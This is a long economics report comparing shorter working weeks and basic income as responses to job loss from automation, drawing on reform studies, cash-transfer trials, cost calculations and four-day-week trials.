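France has twice shortened the working week to create jobs. The left-wing government elected in 1981 wanted a 35-hour week by 1985 to raise employment, according to *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012*, but it stopped after cutting the week from 40 hours to 39. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz later found that this cut had led to job losses. The second attempt reduced the week from 39 hours to 35 with weekly pay unchanged, which raised the hourly wage by 11.4%. It was accompanied by cuts in payroll tax on low-paid staff.

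The 35-hour week started later in firms with fewer than 20 employees. The newest study of the reform, *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026), uses this delay to compare firms that had 22 to 48 employees before the reform with firms that had 10 to 18. By 2001, employment in the larger firms had not changed relative to the smaller ones. Their total hours had fallen by 6% and their output, measured as value added, by 1%.

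On average, employers replaced none of the lost hours. But the payroll tax cuts had cancelled about 60% of the rise in hourly wages, so the unchanged number of jobs reflects both the shorter week and the subsidy. To separate the two effects, Carry and colleagues used differences between firms. Firms with mostly full-time, better-paid staff had to make the full cut in hours but got little tax relief, and their employment fell by about 4%. The researchers estimate that without the tax cuts, jobs in mandated firms overall would also have fallen by 4%, and total hours by 9.5%. Each job the tax cuts saved cost the state 63% of a year's gross wage, before counting any savings on benefits.

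The effect also differed by skill level. According to an earlier summary of the French research, among higher-skilled staff, new hires fully made up for the shorter hours. This is work-sharing as its supporters describe it, but the new jobs went to the people least likely to be unemployed. Lower-skilled staff lost both hours and jobs, although the tax relief was aimed at employers of low-paid workers.

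These numbers warrant caution, partly because the comparison ends in 2001 and so gives little evidence about the long run. Many small firms switched early to claim the tax cuts, and some larger ones were late, so the mandate raised the share of firms on 35 hours by only about 35 percentage points. Separating the effect of the shorter week from that of the subsidy also requires assuming that each effect grows in proportion to a firm's exposure to it. However, Carry and colleagues found that the result held when they checked it against local labour markets, which include new firms and large ones.

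Earlier French studies reached different conclusions. One from 2004 found that firms that moved early to 35 hours gained jobs, but those firms were also receiving tax relief. In a 2009 study, Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer compared regions and found no clear effect. If the 2026 estimates are right, part of the difference comes from crediting the shorter week with jobs that the tax relief had saved.

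### When workers paid: Denmark, the United States and Quebec

The best evidence that work-sharing can create jobs is a century old. In 1919 Danish unions and employers agreed on an eight-hour day in crafts and industry. The share of unionised workers in these trades with an eight-hour day rose from about 5% in 1918 to 95% by January 1920. For people who had worked ten hours a day, six days a week, the change cut the working week from 60 hours to 48, the same 20% reduction as going from 40 hours to 32.

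Gunnesmo and Hansen (2025), in *Labor-Market Effects of Introducing the 8-Hour Workday*, compared more than 60 groups of occupations whose hours fell by different amounts. Employment grew more in the groups with the larger cuts. In Copenhagen, much of the growth came from unskilled workers and women, probably because employers could most easily make up for the shorter hours by hiring more people in unskilled jobs.

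But weekly pay fell. In Copenhagen, where unions were stronger, each 1% cut in hours lowered weekly earnings by about 0.6%. In the rest of the country, hourly wages did not rise at all to compensate.

The Danish study also offers evidence on Senator Cassidy's warning that shorter hours would speed up automation. Types of firm where the shorter hours affected more workers did not install more engine power, and horsepower per worker fell. But hourly labour costs had risen much less than they would under the 32-hour bill, so Danish employers had less reason to buy machines.

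These results have limits too. They come from comparing occupations, so some people hired in one trade may have left another. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether employers replaced all the lost hours or only some. The years after the First World War also brought a recession and some of the worst lockouts in Danish history.

Sweden introduced the eight-hour day in 1920 without a matching cut in pay. In *The Effect of a Massive Wage Push on Income Distribution and Employment*, Bengtsson and Molinder estimate that real wages rose by about 50% between 1919 and the fall in prices of 1921–22. Gunnesmo and Hansen report that employment fell in the manufacturing industries that faced foreign competition and rose in those that did not. This evidence is weak because it compares only four sectors at a time when prices were changing sharply, but it fits the view that protecting weekly pay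 reduces employment mainly where firms can't raise their prices.

The United States ran a similar experiment in the summer of 1933, a few months after the Senate passed Black's 30-hour bill. President Roosevelt asked employers to sign a "re-employment agreement" that limited factory workers to about 35 hours a week and required minimum wages. Price Fishback and colleagues studied the agreement in 2024 and, according to Gunnesmo and Hansen, reached conclusions similar to those for Denmark.

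Of these reforms, this one took place in the conditions closest to a labour surplus. Roughly a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, so employers could usually find suitable people to work the lost hours. But the agreement was temporary, the studies cover a short period, and the economy was starting to recover from the bottom of the Depression while other New Deal measures took effect.

Between 1997 and 2000, Quebec lowered its standard week from 44 hours to 40 without requiring employers to make up the lost earnings. Batut and colleagues describe it as the exception among modern reforms because weekly pay adjusted to the shorter hours. Mikal Skuterud found in 2007 that the change had not created jobs, even in the industries where hours fell most, which suggests that higher hourly wages are not the only thing that stops employers from hiring when hours are cut. However, the law affected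 only people who worked more than 40 hours, so a small gain would have been hard to detect.

| Reform | Cut in standard week | Comparison | Weekly pay | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, from 1985 | In stages, from 40 hours | Industries | Kept | Small gain by 1989, possible loss by 1994 |
| Portugal, 1996 | 44 to 40 | Firms | Kept | Down about 2% |
| France, 2000 | 39 to 35 | Larger and smaller firms | Kept, with tax cuts for employers | None (down about 4% without the tax cuts) |
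| Denmark, 1919 | Up to 12 hours | Occupations | Fell | Up |
| Quebec, 1997–2000 | 44 to 40 | Province and industries | Fell | None |

### Testing the lump-of-labour charge

Critics say that work-sharing rests on the lump-of-labour fallacy. In a column for CEPR, a network of European economists, Batut and colleagues call the idea that a shorter week raises employment a variation on the fallacy. Some supporters of work-sharing have talked as if the amount of work were fixed. The American union leader Samuel Gompers held that as long as one man could not find work, "the hours of work are too long." A Portuguese law of 1983 restricted overtime on the grounds that the country needed to "distribute existing work among as many employees as possible."

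If the amount of work were fixed, employers would replace every lost hour and total hours would stay the same. Instead, total hours fell by about 9% in the affected Portuguese firms and by 6% in the French ones. In Germany, Hunt's early estimates put the fall at 2% to 3% for each hour cut.

Batut and colleagues tested whether shorter hours create jobs, using five reforms in Portugal, Italy, France, Belgium and Slovenia between 1996 and 2003. Within each country, they compared industries where many people worked above the new limit with industries where few did. Hours per worker fell about 1.4% more in the first group. If employers had hired enough people to make up the lost hours, employment there would have risen by about the same percentage. Instead it fell by 2.6%, although a change that size could be due to chance.

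This estimate is enough to reject full replacement of the lost hours, but not partial replacement. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 6% of employment to a gain of about 0.7%, and a gain of 0.7% would mean that employers had replaced half the lost hours. The method also measures only differences between industries, so it can't detect a rise or fall in employment across a whole country. Some of the reforms hardly changed anything. Italy's cut from 48 hours to 40, on paper the biggest of the five, affected only 18% of employees because most Italian workers already had shorter hours under collective agreements.

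In their review *Ein Jahrhundert wöchentlicher Arbeitszeitverkürzungen* ("A century of reductions in weekly working time"), Dammerer and List (2026) found 214 studies from 30 countries and combined 1,223 estimates of employment effects from 39 of them. Across countries and periods, cutting the standard week by one hour generally had no statistically significant effect on employment. They found no sign that journals had favoured one kind of result, but the choice of method did affect the estimates.

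An average close to zero is evidence against the claim that shorter hours create many jobs, and also against opponents' claim that they destroy many, at least for cuts of the size that governments have usually made. If total hours fall but the number of jobs stays the same, people with jobs work less without helping unemployed people find work. The earlier calculation suggested that employers would have to replace about two-fifths of the hours lost to a 32-hour week to employ every American who says they want a job. Hunt's most favourable estimate for Germany was that employers replaced about a quarter of the lost hours.

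### Short-time work in recessions

Many countries already use shorter hours to save jobs, but only temporarily. Under a short-time work scheme, an employer whose orders have fallen cuts everyone's hours instead of laying people off, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. The best-known scheme is Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, which normally covers 60% of lost net earnings, or 67% for parents.

Suppose orders at the laundry fall by 20% in a recession. The laundry could lay off 20 of its 100 staff or put all 100 on 32 hours. Under a short-time work scheme, each person earns $640 from the laundry and, ignoring tax, about $96 from the state, for a total of $736. The laundry's wage bill falls by a fifth, just as it would with layoffs, and its hourly labour cost doesn't rise. When orders recover, it still has its trained staff.

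Short-time work avoids most of the obstacles to permanent work-sharing. The employer doesn't have to recruit anybody, so it needs no new skills and takes on no new fixed costs. In 2009 the German economy shrank by more than 5%, but unemployment barely rose. Short-time work was one reason, along with company agreements that let staff use up hours they had banked earlier.

Short-time work schemes suit a temporary fall in demand. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's scheme during and after the 2008 financial crisis and found that it saved many jobs while firms received the subsidy, but the gain did not last after the payments stopped. Automation is a more permanent change. If the laundry's machines will always do a fifth of the work, a subsidy meant to last until the work returns will have to continue forever or end in the layoffs it was meant to prevent. Short-time work could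 still give people a year or two of income while they retrain.

### Keeping jobs while machines take over the work

Most of the permanent reforms were meant to get employers to hire people they did not otherwise need. After automation, the task is easier in one respect, because employers only have to keep the workers they already have. Those workers know the job, and the extra output per hour can pay for their shorter week.

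The closest thing to evidence for this comes from the Portuguese firms that cut their hours by collective agreement before the 1996 law. Asai and colleagues found that output per hour in these firms rose in line with hourly pay, and that neither employment nor sales fell. But the firms that agreed early were probably those that could cut hours at the lowest cost. Their results are a good guide to what happens when a productive firm agrees to a shorter week, but not to what happens when a law forces the remaining firms to adopt one.

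Skidelsky argues that rising productivity made the long fall in working hours possible, but that unions and laws brought it about. British productivity grew by 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1973 but has grown by an average of only 0.4% a year since 2008. Full-time hours stopped falling around 1980.

The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act would cut hours whether or not productivity had risen enough to offset the cut. To offset it fully within the four years its sponsors describe, output per hour would have to grow by nearly 6% a year, twice the rate of the post-war boom. At 3% a year, it would take between seven and eight years. If AI does not deliver that much growth in time, the bill would act more like the Portuguese law than like a way of sharing existing gains. The eight-hour cut is also larger than any modern reform in the table, and nobody knows whether it would have twice the effects measured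 for four-hour cuts.

The number of jobs a shorter week saves also depends on how many would have come back without it. If the laundry lays off 20 people after the machines arrive, its labour cost falls from $2.00 a shirt to $1.60. Competition may then bring down its prices, and customers may send more shirts. With 10% more shirts, it needs 88 people at 40 hours, so it can take back eight of the 20. With 25% more, it can take back all of them. But if it keeps everyone on 32 hours at full pay, its labour cost stays at $2.00 a shirt, so its prices don't fall and customers don't send more.

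In the first case the shorter week saves 12 jobs, not 20. In the second it saves none, and the town has chosen free time for laundry workers over cheaper laundry. Shorter hours are therefore most useful for saving jobs where customers would not buy much more at a lower price. An insurance office is probably like this, since people don't make more claims when claims become cheaper to process.

The studies of past reforms cannot establish how many jobs a shorter week would save from automation, because they isolate the effect of hours by comparing firms, industries or regions that had much the same technology. A direct test would follow employers who adopted the same labour-saving machines, some with a shorter week and some without. So far economists have mostly had to simulate that comparison, as *Exploring policy responses to labour-saving technologies* (D'Alessandro, Distefano and colleagues,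 2025) does for France.

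## What people do when they receive a basic income

A shorter working week cuts hours by rule, whereas a basic income shares out work only if people choose to work less. Van Parijs expects some people to do so. Others might stop working altogether or carry on as before.

### Why theory predicts less work

A basic income can reduce work in two ways. The first is the income effect that Dimick raised, in which people with more money tend to take more free time. The second is that the taxes that fund the payment reduce what people keep from each hour of work, so they give up less money by taking time off.

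Trials measure only the income effect, because a charity or an existing budget supplies the money and nobody's taxes go up. In a trial, the shop assistant on $18,000 a year in Dimick's scheme would get $6,000 on top of her wages. If the whole country adopted the scheme, her new tax would cancel the payment, but she would lose a third less take-home pay when she took a day off. For her, a trial exaggerates the income effect and misses the tax effect. Trials are a better guide to people with very low earnings, who would still be well ahead after tax.

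A payment could also increase work, for example by covering a car repair or a childcare deposit. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that theory alone can't settle the effect on work once people have to search for jobs and bargain over pay and conditions. In one version of the model, a small payment makes job seekers choosier, while a large one makes them less choosy because they can afford to accept lower wages for more pleasant work.

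### The OpenResearch trial in the United States

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenResearch, an institute backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities in Texas and Illinois paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the $1,000 payments raised it by roughly 40%.

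Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, estimate that recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week than the control group, which averaged 30.3 hours. Both figures include people without jobs. The margin of error runs from almost no difference to 2.5 fewer hours.

Employment was 4.1 percentage points lower among recipients than in the control group, where the rate was 63%. The size of this gap is uncertain because the preferred estimate combines two sources that differ widely. The gap was 2.3 points in surveys alone and 6.6 points in employers' reports to state agencies.

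Most of the fall in hours came from people being out of work rather than working shorter weeks. They had generally left their main job, not just a second one. This may reflect the jobs on offer, since 44% of participants who had work at the start wanted more or fewer hours than they had. Recipients' average spell without a job was 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months. Partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents.

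Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no increase in childcare time and no improvement in job quality, and they could rule out a wage rise of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business, but few did. People in their twenties cut their work the most, and there is weak evidence that they studied more.

The effects grew during the trial, a possible sign that people were drifting away from work, but recipients searched for jobs more in the final year. After the payments ended, the gap in employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

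### Germany, Finland and Alaska

Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen paid people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, with money from private donors. More than two million people applied. The organisers accepted only people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone, had a personal income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month and had not been unemployed for more than a year. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* gives the number of recipients as 122. Bernhard and colleagues compare 107 of them with 1,580 similar people who got only small fees for answering surveys.

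Recipients were as likely to have a job as people in the control group. Their weekly working hours rose by 1.4 during the trial, while the control group's rose by 2.8, so the payment appears to have reduced hours by about 1.3 a week. This could easily be chance because there were so few recipients, and the margin of error runs from a fall of 3.3 hours to a rise of 0.6. About 3% of recipients seem to have switched to part-time work, which could also be chance.

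In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid a basic income of €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen people who had been on minimum unemployment benefits. Nobody could opt out, so the sample was not limited to people who wanted to take part. The payment replaced a benefit of the same size, so people who stayed unemployed were no richer, but those who found work could keep the payment.

*Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen, 2021) reports that Finland's basic income experiment reduced the share of a full-time wage that people lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits by 23 percentage points, or €460 a month on a job paying €2,000 a month. Yet days in work did not change measurably in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked six more days than the control group, according to the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results*. New unemployment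 rules affected the two groups differently in 2018, so the basic income may not explain the difference.

The trial also freed recipients from the duty to look for work. They still made heavy use of employment services, according to VATT's *The Finnish basic income experiment failed to produce any sizable short term* (2021). Finland's result gives little support to the idea that means tests are the main thing keeping people out of work, or to the idea that people look for jobs only because officials make them.

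Alaska's dividend is the closest thing to a permanent basic income in the United States. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident, including children, a yearly share of the earnings from its oil fund. In 2019 the dividend was $1,606, or about $134 a month. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with other states and found that the dividend did not affect employment but increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

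Because everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, this comparison includes the effect of their spending on local jobs, which trials miss. Shops may need more staff when residents spend the money there, and this could hide a fall in how much people want to work. But Alaskans pay no income tax to fund the dividend, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of such a tax.

| Study | Recipients | Payment | Comparison | Employment | Hours |
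|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 2,000 people on $50 a month | Down 4.1 points | Down 1.3 a week |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 people living alone | €1,200 a month for 3 years | 1,580 similar people | No change | Down 1.3 a week, possibly by chance |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for 2 years, replacing a benefit | Others on the same benefit | No change in the first year, 6 more days in the second | Not compared |
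| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly all residents | $1,606 in 2019 | Other states | No change | Part-time work up 1.8 points |

### Why the results differ

The American and German results are closer than they first appear. The estimated fall in hours is the same in both, and the German trial's margin of error on employment, about five points either way, includes the American fall of 4.1 points. A German trial with 1,000 recipients might have found a similar fall in employment.

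If the difference is real, it may be due to who took part and how easily they could reduce their hours. Nearly all the Germans were in work or training at the start, whereas only 58% of the Americans had a job. German law also gives many employees a right to request part-time hours, which makes it easier to work less without quitting.

Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen's *Has the dream of a basic income now been shattered?* offers another reason. Americans have no general right to paid holidays or parental leave, so some recipients may have used the money to take time off that Germans already had. Over a year, 1.3 hours a week comes to between eight and nine working days, less than half of Germany's legal minimum of 20 days' holiday. This could explain why a new mother stayed at home longer, but it is less convincing for the people who spent longer between jobs.

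The amount matters too. The city of Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid residents $400 a month for less than a year, and a trial called Baby's First Years gave new mothers $333 a month. Researchers found that neither had a significant effect on employment. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) draw their review of American pilots from a Stanford list that includes "any program that disburses regular, unconditional cash payments." A count of pilots in which people kept working is therefore of little use unless it separates them by the size and duration of the payments.

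The philosopher Karl Widerquist, in *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into*, suggests as a rule of thumb that small payments to people who work little tend to increase work, while larger payments to people with full-time jobs often reduce it. The rule fits many of the results, but not all. The German payment raised household income by 46% to 110%, more than the American one did, yet hardly anyone left work.

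A guaranteed income can reduce employment much more if it is withdrawn as people earn more. Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos found in *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* that a guaranteed income in Barcelona reduced participation in work by 22%, and by more for families who lost the benefit faster as their earnings rose. In the OpenResearch trial, the fall in employment was about 6.5% of the control group's rate. The families and labour markets were different, so the means test may not account for the whole gap. But Barcelona's programme was not a basic income, and critics should not treat its result as the effect of one.

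In an analysis of 115 studies of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries, by contrast, payments increased work on average. Knight (2026) summarises the analysis, first issued in 2024, in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash*. A farmer who could never save enough for a second cow, for example, can buy one and then has more to do. Few people in rich countries are in that position, so the finding is weak evidence about what a basic income would do there.

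None of these trials can show how people would respond to a payment they expected to last for life. Someone who will be paid for three years has good reason to keep a job she'll need in the fourth. Or she might treat the three years as her one chance to take a long break, in which case a permanent payment would have a smaller effect in any given year.

### How much work a basic income would share out

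A fall of 1.3 hours is just over 3% of a 40-hour week. A 32-hour week cuts working hours by 20%, about six times as much. If 100 full-time workers each worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, they would free 130 hours, enough for four new 32-hour jobs. An eight-hour cut would free enough for 25. Both figures assume that employers replace every lost hour, which they have not done after past cuts in the working week.

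In one respect, this comparison favors basic income, because the OpenResearch payment was large and went to people with low incomes. In a national scheme, many full-time workers would pay more in tax than they received. The new taxes could still lead some of them to cut their hours, perhaps substantially, but the trials can't show how many. Cuts in partners' hours would also add to the total reduction.

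Americans who reduced their work mostly gave up whole jobs or put off taking them. This also fits badly with Van Parijs's picture, in which a busy person gives up a day of work and an unemployed neighbour takes it. It is closer to Groot's example, in which two of the ten people stay out of work and the other eight work full-time. One practical advantage is that an employer can fill a whole job more easily than a single day a week. However, the pattern also raises Dimick's worry again about a society divided into workers and non-workers.

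No trial has shown that other people took up the hours recipients gave up. The 1,000 OpenResearch recipients together gave up about 1,300 hours of work a week, equivalent to 32 or 33 full-time jobs spread over 19 counties. Even if employers filled all those jobs, a survey of participants would not show it. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the claim that basic income shares out work, namely that it frees a little work that somebody else might do.

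### Whether less work is a loss

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the trial's 1.3-hour result. Gerena (2024), who runs a charity that gives people cash, complains in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* that many reporters and pundits took the trial to show that a guaranteed income makes people "less productive." Mureithi cites the result as evidence against the claim that such payments inevitably make people unwilling to work.

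The critics have a reasonable case. Recipients produced less for the market, and the researchers found no gain in training, care or job quality large enough to make up for it. If a national scheme had the same effect, the country would have fewer goods and services, and the people still working would have to support the rest.

Widerquist thinks supporters make a mistake when they defend a basic income by insisting that recipients keep working. Any payment large enough to live on lets people refuse a job, and he considers this one of its purposes. When a trial in Stockton, California, seemed to increase employment, the mayor publicized the result. In Widerquist's view, this made it harder to defend later trials with larger payments, in which people would probably work less.

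He goes too far in claiming that no participant in such trials drops out of the labour force, which is hard to reconcile with the OpenResearch result. But his main argument doesn't depend on that claim. If people in the worst jobs can afford to work less, employers may have to offer better pay or conditions to keep them. A trial can't test this, because a restaurant won't raise its wages when one waiter in a thousand has a basic income.

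The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that when someone with a basic income chooses to work less, everyone else is about as well off as before. Suppose a waiter earns $100 for a Friday shift. Other people get about $100 worth of service from him and give up about $100 worth of goods when he spends his wages. If he gets a basic income and takes the Friday off, they lose the service but keep the goods those wages would have bought. Christiano guesses that work benefits other people slightly more than leisure does, by perhaps 10% of what the worker earns.

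When the waiter skips his Friday shift and spends his basic income, other people do have to give something up. But they would have to give it up even if he worked the shift, because he would get the payment either way. It is therefore part of the cost of the payment, and adding it as a cost of idleness would count it twice.

Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) also treats lost tax revenue, rather than lost work, as the main cost of people's response. Recipients of a small payment gain roughly the amount they receive, whether or not they change their hours, because those who cut their hours were close to indifferent about the work they gave up. But the government loses the tax on that work. In Germany, the estimated loss was about €94 a month for each €1,200 paid, though the true loss could have been zero. Vivalt and colleagues estimate a smaller loss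 in America, about 4 cents per dollar, because people on low incomes pay little tax on their wages.

The two sides therefore cite different numbers from the same trial. People who count all the lost earnings as a loss will point to the 28 cents by which household income fell for each dollar paid, while those who think the free time was worth at least as much to recipients as the earnings they gave up will point to the 4 cents.

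The smaller figure is the better measure of what recipients' choices cost everyone else, provided recipients judged their own interests well. A young man who spends three years out of work may later regret missing the experience, although it is mildly reassuring that the gap narrowed after the payments ended. The figure would be larger in a national scheme, because higher tax rates would make each lost hour of work cost the government more, and a shrinking tax base could force rates up again.

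### What changes in a labour surplus

The argument so far rests on the assumption that nobody replaces the waiter when he stops working on Fridays. In a labour surplus, an unemployed neighbour could take the shift. The restaurant would serve as many meals as before, and the neighbour would pay tax on the wages. This would remove the loss of output and most of the loss of revenue, and give work to someone who wanted it. Less work by one person would then benefit another, as in Groot's account.

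The United States is not in that position, so if recipients gave up work today, much of it might go undone. The OpenResearch trial also took place while wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly. Leaving a job is fairly safe when jobs are plentiful, but in a labour surplus people might keep theirs for fear of never finding another. A basic income would then free less work for others when they needed it most.

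The jobs people leave when they receive a basic income may also be a poor match for the workers automation displaces. In the OpenResearch trial, people without a degree seemed to reduce their work more than graduates did. If AI displaces paralegals and the basic income leads warehouse workers to quit, the paralegals would have to take a large pay cut to fill the vacancies.

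## What each policy costs and who pays

The government would pay for a basic income, so the cost would appear in its public accounts. Employers would pay most of the immediate cost of a 32-hour week, and no finance ministry would calculate the total, which is one reason shorter hours look cheaper.

A fair comparison of the two policies must count three things: public cost, private cost and lost output. Public cost is what the government spends or fails to collect. Private cost is what firms, customers and workers give up. Lost output is the goods and services that nobody produces because people work less. When money moves from one person to another, one loses what the other gains, but nobody receives lost output, although the people who work less gain free time.

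### Gross and net cost

The gross cost of a basic income is the payment multiplied by the number of recipients. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 275 million people aged 16 and over in the United States would cost

$12,000 × 275 million = $3.3 trillion a year

This is roughly a tenth of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. GDP is a little over $30 trillion. A larger payment of $15,000 a year to every person, including children, would cost over $5 trillion, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* The federal government now spends only slightly more than that on everything except defence and interest.

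Most recipients of a basic income would also pay the tax that funds it, so the net cost is the total paid out minus what recipients pay back. With a flat tax on all income, the rate needed is the payment divided by the mean income. If the mean income is $60,000, a payment of $12,000 requires a 20% tax, and somebody who earns $60,000 breaks even.

Here is the same scheme in a country of five people whose incomes average $60,000:

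| Income | Tax at 20% | Basic income | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | +$8,000 |
| $40,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | +$4,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $180,000 | $36,000 | $12,000 | −$24,000 |

The gross cost is $60,000, but the net cost is only $24,000, the amount that the richest person gives to the three poorest. A negative income tax could produce the same result. The government would collect $24,000 from the richest person and send it to the three poorest, while the fourth person would neither pay nor receive anything. The government's budget would look less than half the size, but each person would have as much to spend as under a basic income. The gross cost is therefore of little use in judging whether a country can afford a basic income.

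The accountant in Dimick's example did worse on the same $60,000 because the one-third tax there also funds other public spending. At this mean income, it would raise more than three times the cost of the $6,000 payment. The 20% tax funds only the basic income, so people would pay it on top of their existing taxes.

### Why the tax matters to people who break even

The person on $60,000 is no richer or poorer, but she now keeps less of each extra dollar she earns. Suppose existing taxes take 30 cents of that dollar. An extra eight-hour shift at $30 an hour used to leave her with $168, but with another 20% tax it leaves her with $120, and she may decide to stay at home.

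If she does, the country loses the work from that shift, even though the scheme moved no money to or from her on balance. Economists often approximate this kind of loss as growing with the square of the tax rate, so raising the rate from 30% to 50% would make the loss nearly three times as large. The net cost excludes this loss and can therefore understate the expense of a basic income, while the gross cost overstates it.

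The 20% rate also assumes that people keep earning as much as before and that the government can tax all their income. If mean income fell by 5%, the rate would have to rise to about 21%. If a quarter of all income escaped the tax through deductions and avoidance, the rate would have to be nearly 27%.

Before Switzerland's 2016 referendum on a basic income, campaigners suggested paying each adult 2,500 francs a month and each child 625 francs. The Swiss government put the gross cost at 208 billion francs a year, about 30% of GDP. It calculated that savings on existing benefits would cover 55 billion and that deducting the basic income from people's wages would cover another 128 billion, leaving a gap of 25 billion.

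The gap was so small because of the deduction. Someone who took a part-time job at 2,000 francs a month would have had the same income as someone who did not work, which amounts to a 100% tax on low earnings. A lower tax on those earnings would have required raising more from people with higher incomes. Voters rejected the proposal, with 77% against.

### Replacing existing benefits

Some supporters, particularly libertarians, would avoid new taxes by abolishing existing benefits and sharing out the money equally. This adds nothing to public spending.

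Existing benefits go mostly to people who need them, so funding a basic income by dividing the same money equally would leave those people with less. Suppose a government pays a pensioner and a disabled man in a town of ten people $20,000 a year each. If it divides that $40,000 equally among all ten, everyone gets $4,000 a year. The other eight gain that amount, while the two who relied on the benefits each lose $16,000.

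Dynan and colleagues point out that in the United States, even a basic income of $15,000 a year would be less than two-thirds of the average Social Security retirement benefit. A retiree on the average benefit would therefore lose more than $7,500 a year if the basic income replaced it. If the government also abolished Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, she would have to buy private cover out of that smaller income.

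A 2019 review by Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein found that a basic income would shift support towards households that have no children, older people or disabled members, and would give more of the money to middle-income households. To protect people who now receive benefits, a government would have to spend much more, which would again require a tax.

### The 25% break-even

For a 32-hour week at full pay, the equivalent sum starts with unit labour cost, the amount of pay that goes into each unit of output:

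unit labour cost = hourly pay ÷ output per hour

Since hourly pay rises by 25%, unit labour cost stays the same only if output per hour does too.

If output per hour rises by only 10%, the laundry needs about 114 people instead of 100 to clean the same 40,000 shirts a week. Its wage bill rises from $80,000 to about $91,000 a week, and someone has to pay the extra $11,000.

The owners could cover the cost from profits, if the profits are large enough. Supporters argue that employers can afford it because they have kept so much of the gains from past productivity growth. Sataua cites figures from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, showing that productivity has grown by roughly 90% since 1979 while a typical worker's hourly pay has grown by about 33%. If pay had kept up, it would be 43% higher today, so a 25% rise would recover only part of the difference.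 This is a good argument about the economy as a whole, but we can't tell from it which employers have the money. Some of the gains went to highly paid staff, and a laundry with thin profits may never have received any.

If the laundry passes the cost on to customers instead, each shirt costs about 27 cents more. Customers who use the laundry most pay the most, whatever their income.

Workers could also pay, even under a law that forbids pay cuts. The 2024 version of the Sanders bill protects weekly pay but doesn't guarantee future raises. Suppose hourly output grows by 2% a year after the change and the laundry raises pay only in line with prices. The labour cost of a shirt would take between six and seven years to return to its old level, and the staff would have paid for their shorter week by going without raises they might otherwise have had.

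Taxpayers pay for a shorter working week where the government is the employer. A city with 1,000 bus drivers on 40 hours needs 1,250 of them on 32 hours to run the same timetable. At $60,000 per driver, the wage bill rises from $60 million to $75 million a year. The city can raise taxes, raise fares or run fewer buses.

South Cambridgeshire District Council in England saved considerable money with a four-day week while maintaining or improving its services, according to Schor's article *The Four-Day Workweek* in New Labor Forum. The council could not match other employers' salaries, and the extra day off made its jobs more attractive. That advantage would shrink if every employer offered a four-day week.

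Supporters of a shorter week also rarely mention its cost in lost tax revenue, because this cost arises even when the 25% target is met. Suppose AI makes a worker on $800 a week 25% more productive. Her employer could pay her $1,000 for the same hours, or $800 for 32 hours. At the 2022 average federal tax rate of 20.6%, the government would collect about $41 a week from the raise, or more than $2,100 a year, but no extra tax if she took the day off instead.

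Whether that leaves her better off depends on how much she values the time. But a government that wanted to spend the gains from automation on pensions, health care or a basic income would have less to spend.

### What the four-day-week trials found

Supporters of shorter hours often say that a four-day week adds little cost to share out, because people get as much done in four days as in five. Most of their evidence comes from trials run by 4 Day Week Global, in which companies receive two months of coaching and then try the new schedule for six months. The model is "100–80–100", meaning 100% of pay for 80% of the time, in return for 100% of the previous output. *Four Days a Week* (Goldberg, 2025), a review of Schor's book about the trials, reports that they covered 245 organisations and 8,700 employees.

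The largest trial with comparison firms covers part of this group. *Work time reduction via a four-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and others, 2025, in *Nature Human Behaviour*) followed 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six countries, according to ZME Science. The comparison group was twelve other companies that had attended an information session about the trials but had not joined one.

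In March 2024, the journal rejected the first version of the paper, which had no comparison group. One reviewer pointed out that the improvements could simply reflect the passage of time. The researchers then surveyed staff at the twelve companies twice, six months apart, without telling them that the survey was linked to the four-day week. The staff's hours and wellbeing hardly changed.

Employees at the trial companies reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health. Better sleep, less fatigue and a sense of coping better with work seemed to explain much of the improvement, according to the Science Media Centre. Most of the benefits remained after a year.

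HealthDay notes that the average working week fell by about five hours, not the full eight. People whose hours fell by eight or more reported the largest improvements. This supports the idea that shorter hours caused the improvements, though people who cut the full eight hours may also have had jobs that were easier to rearrange.

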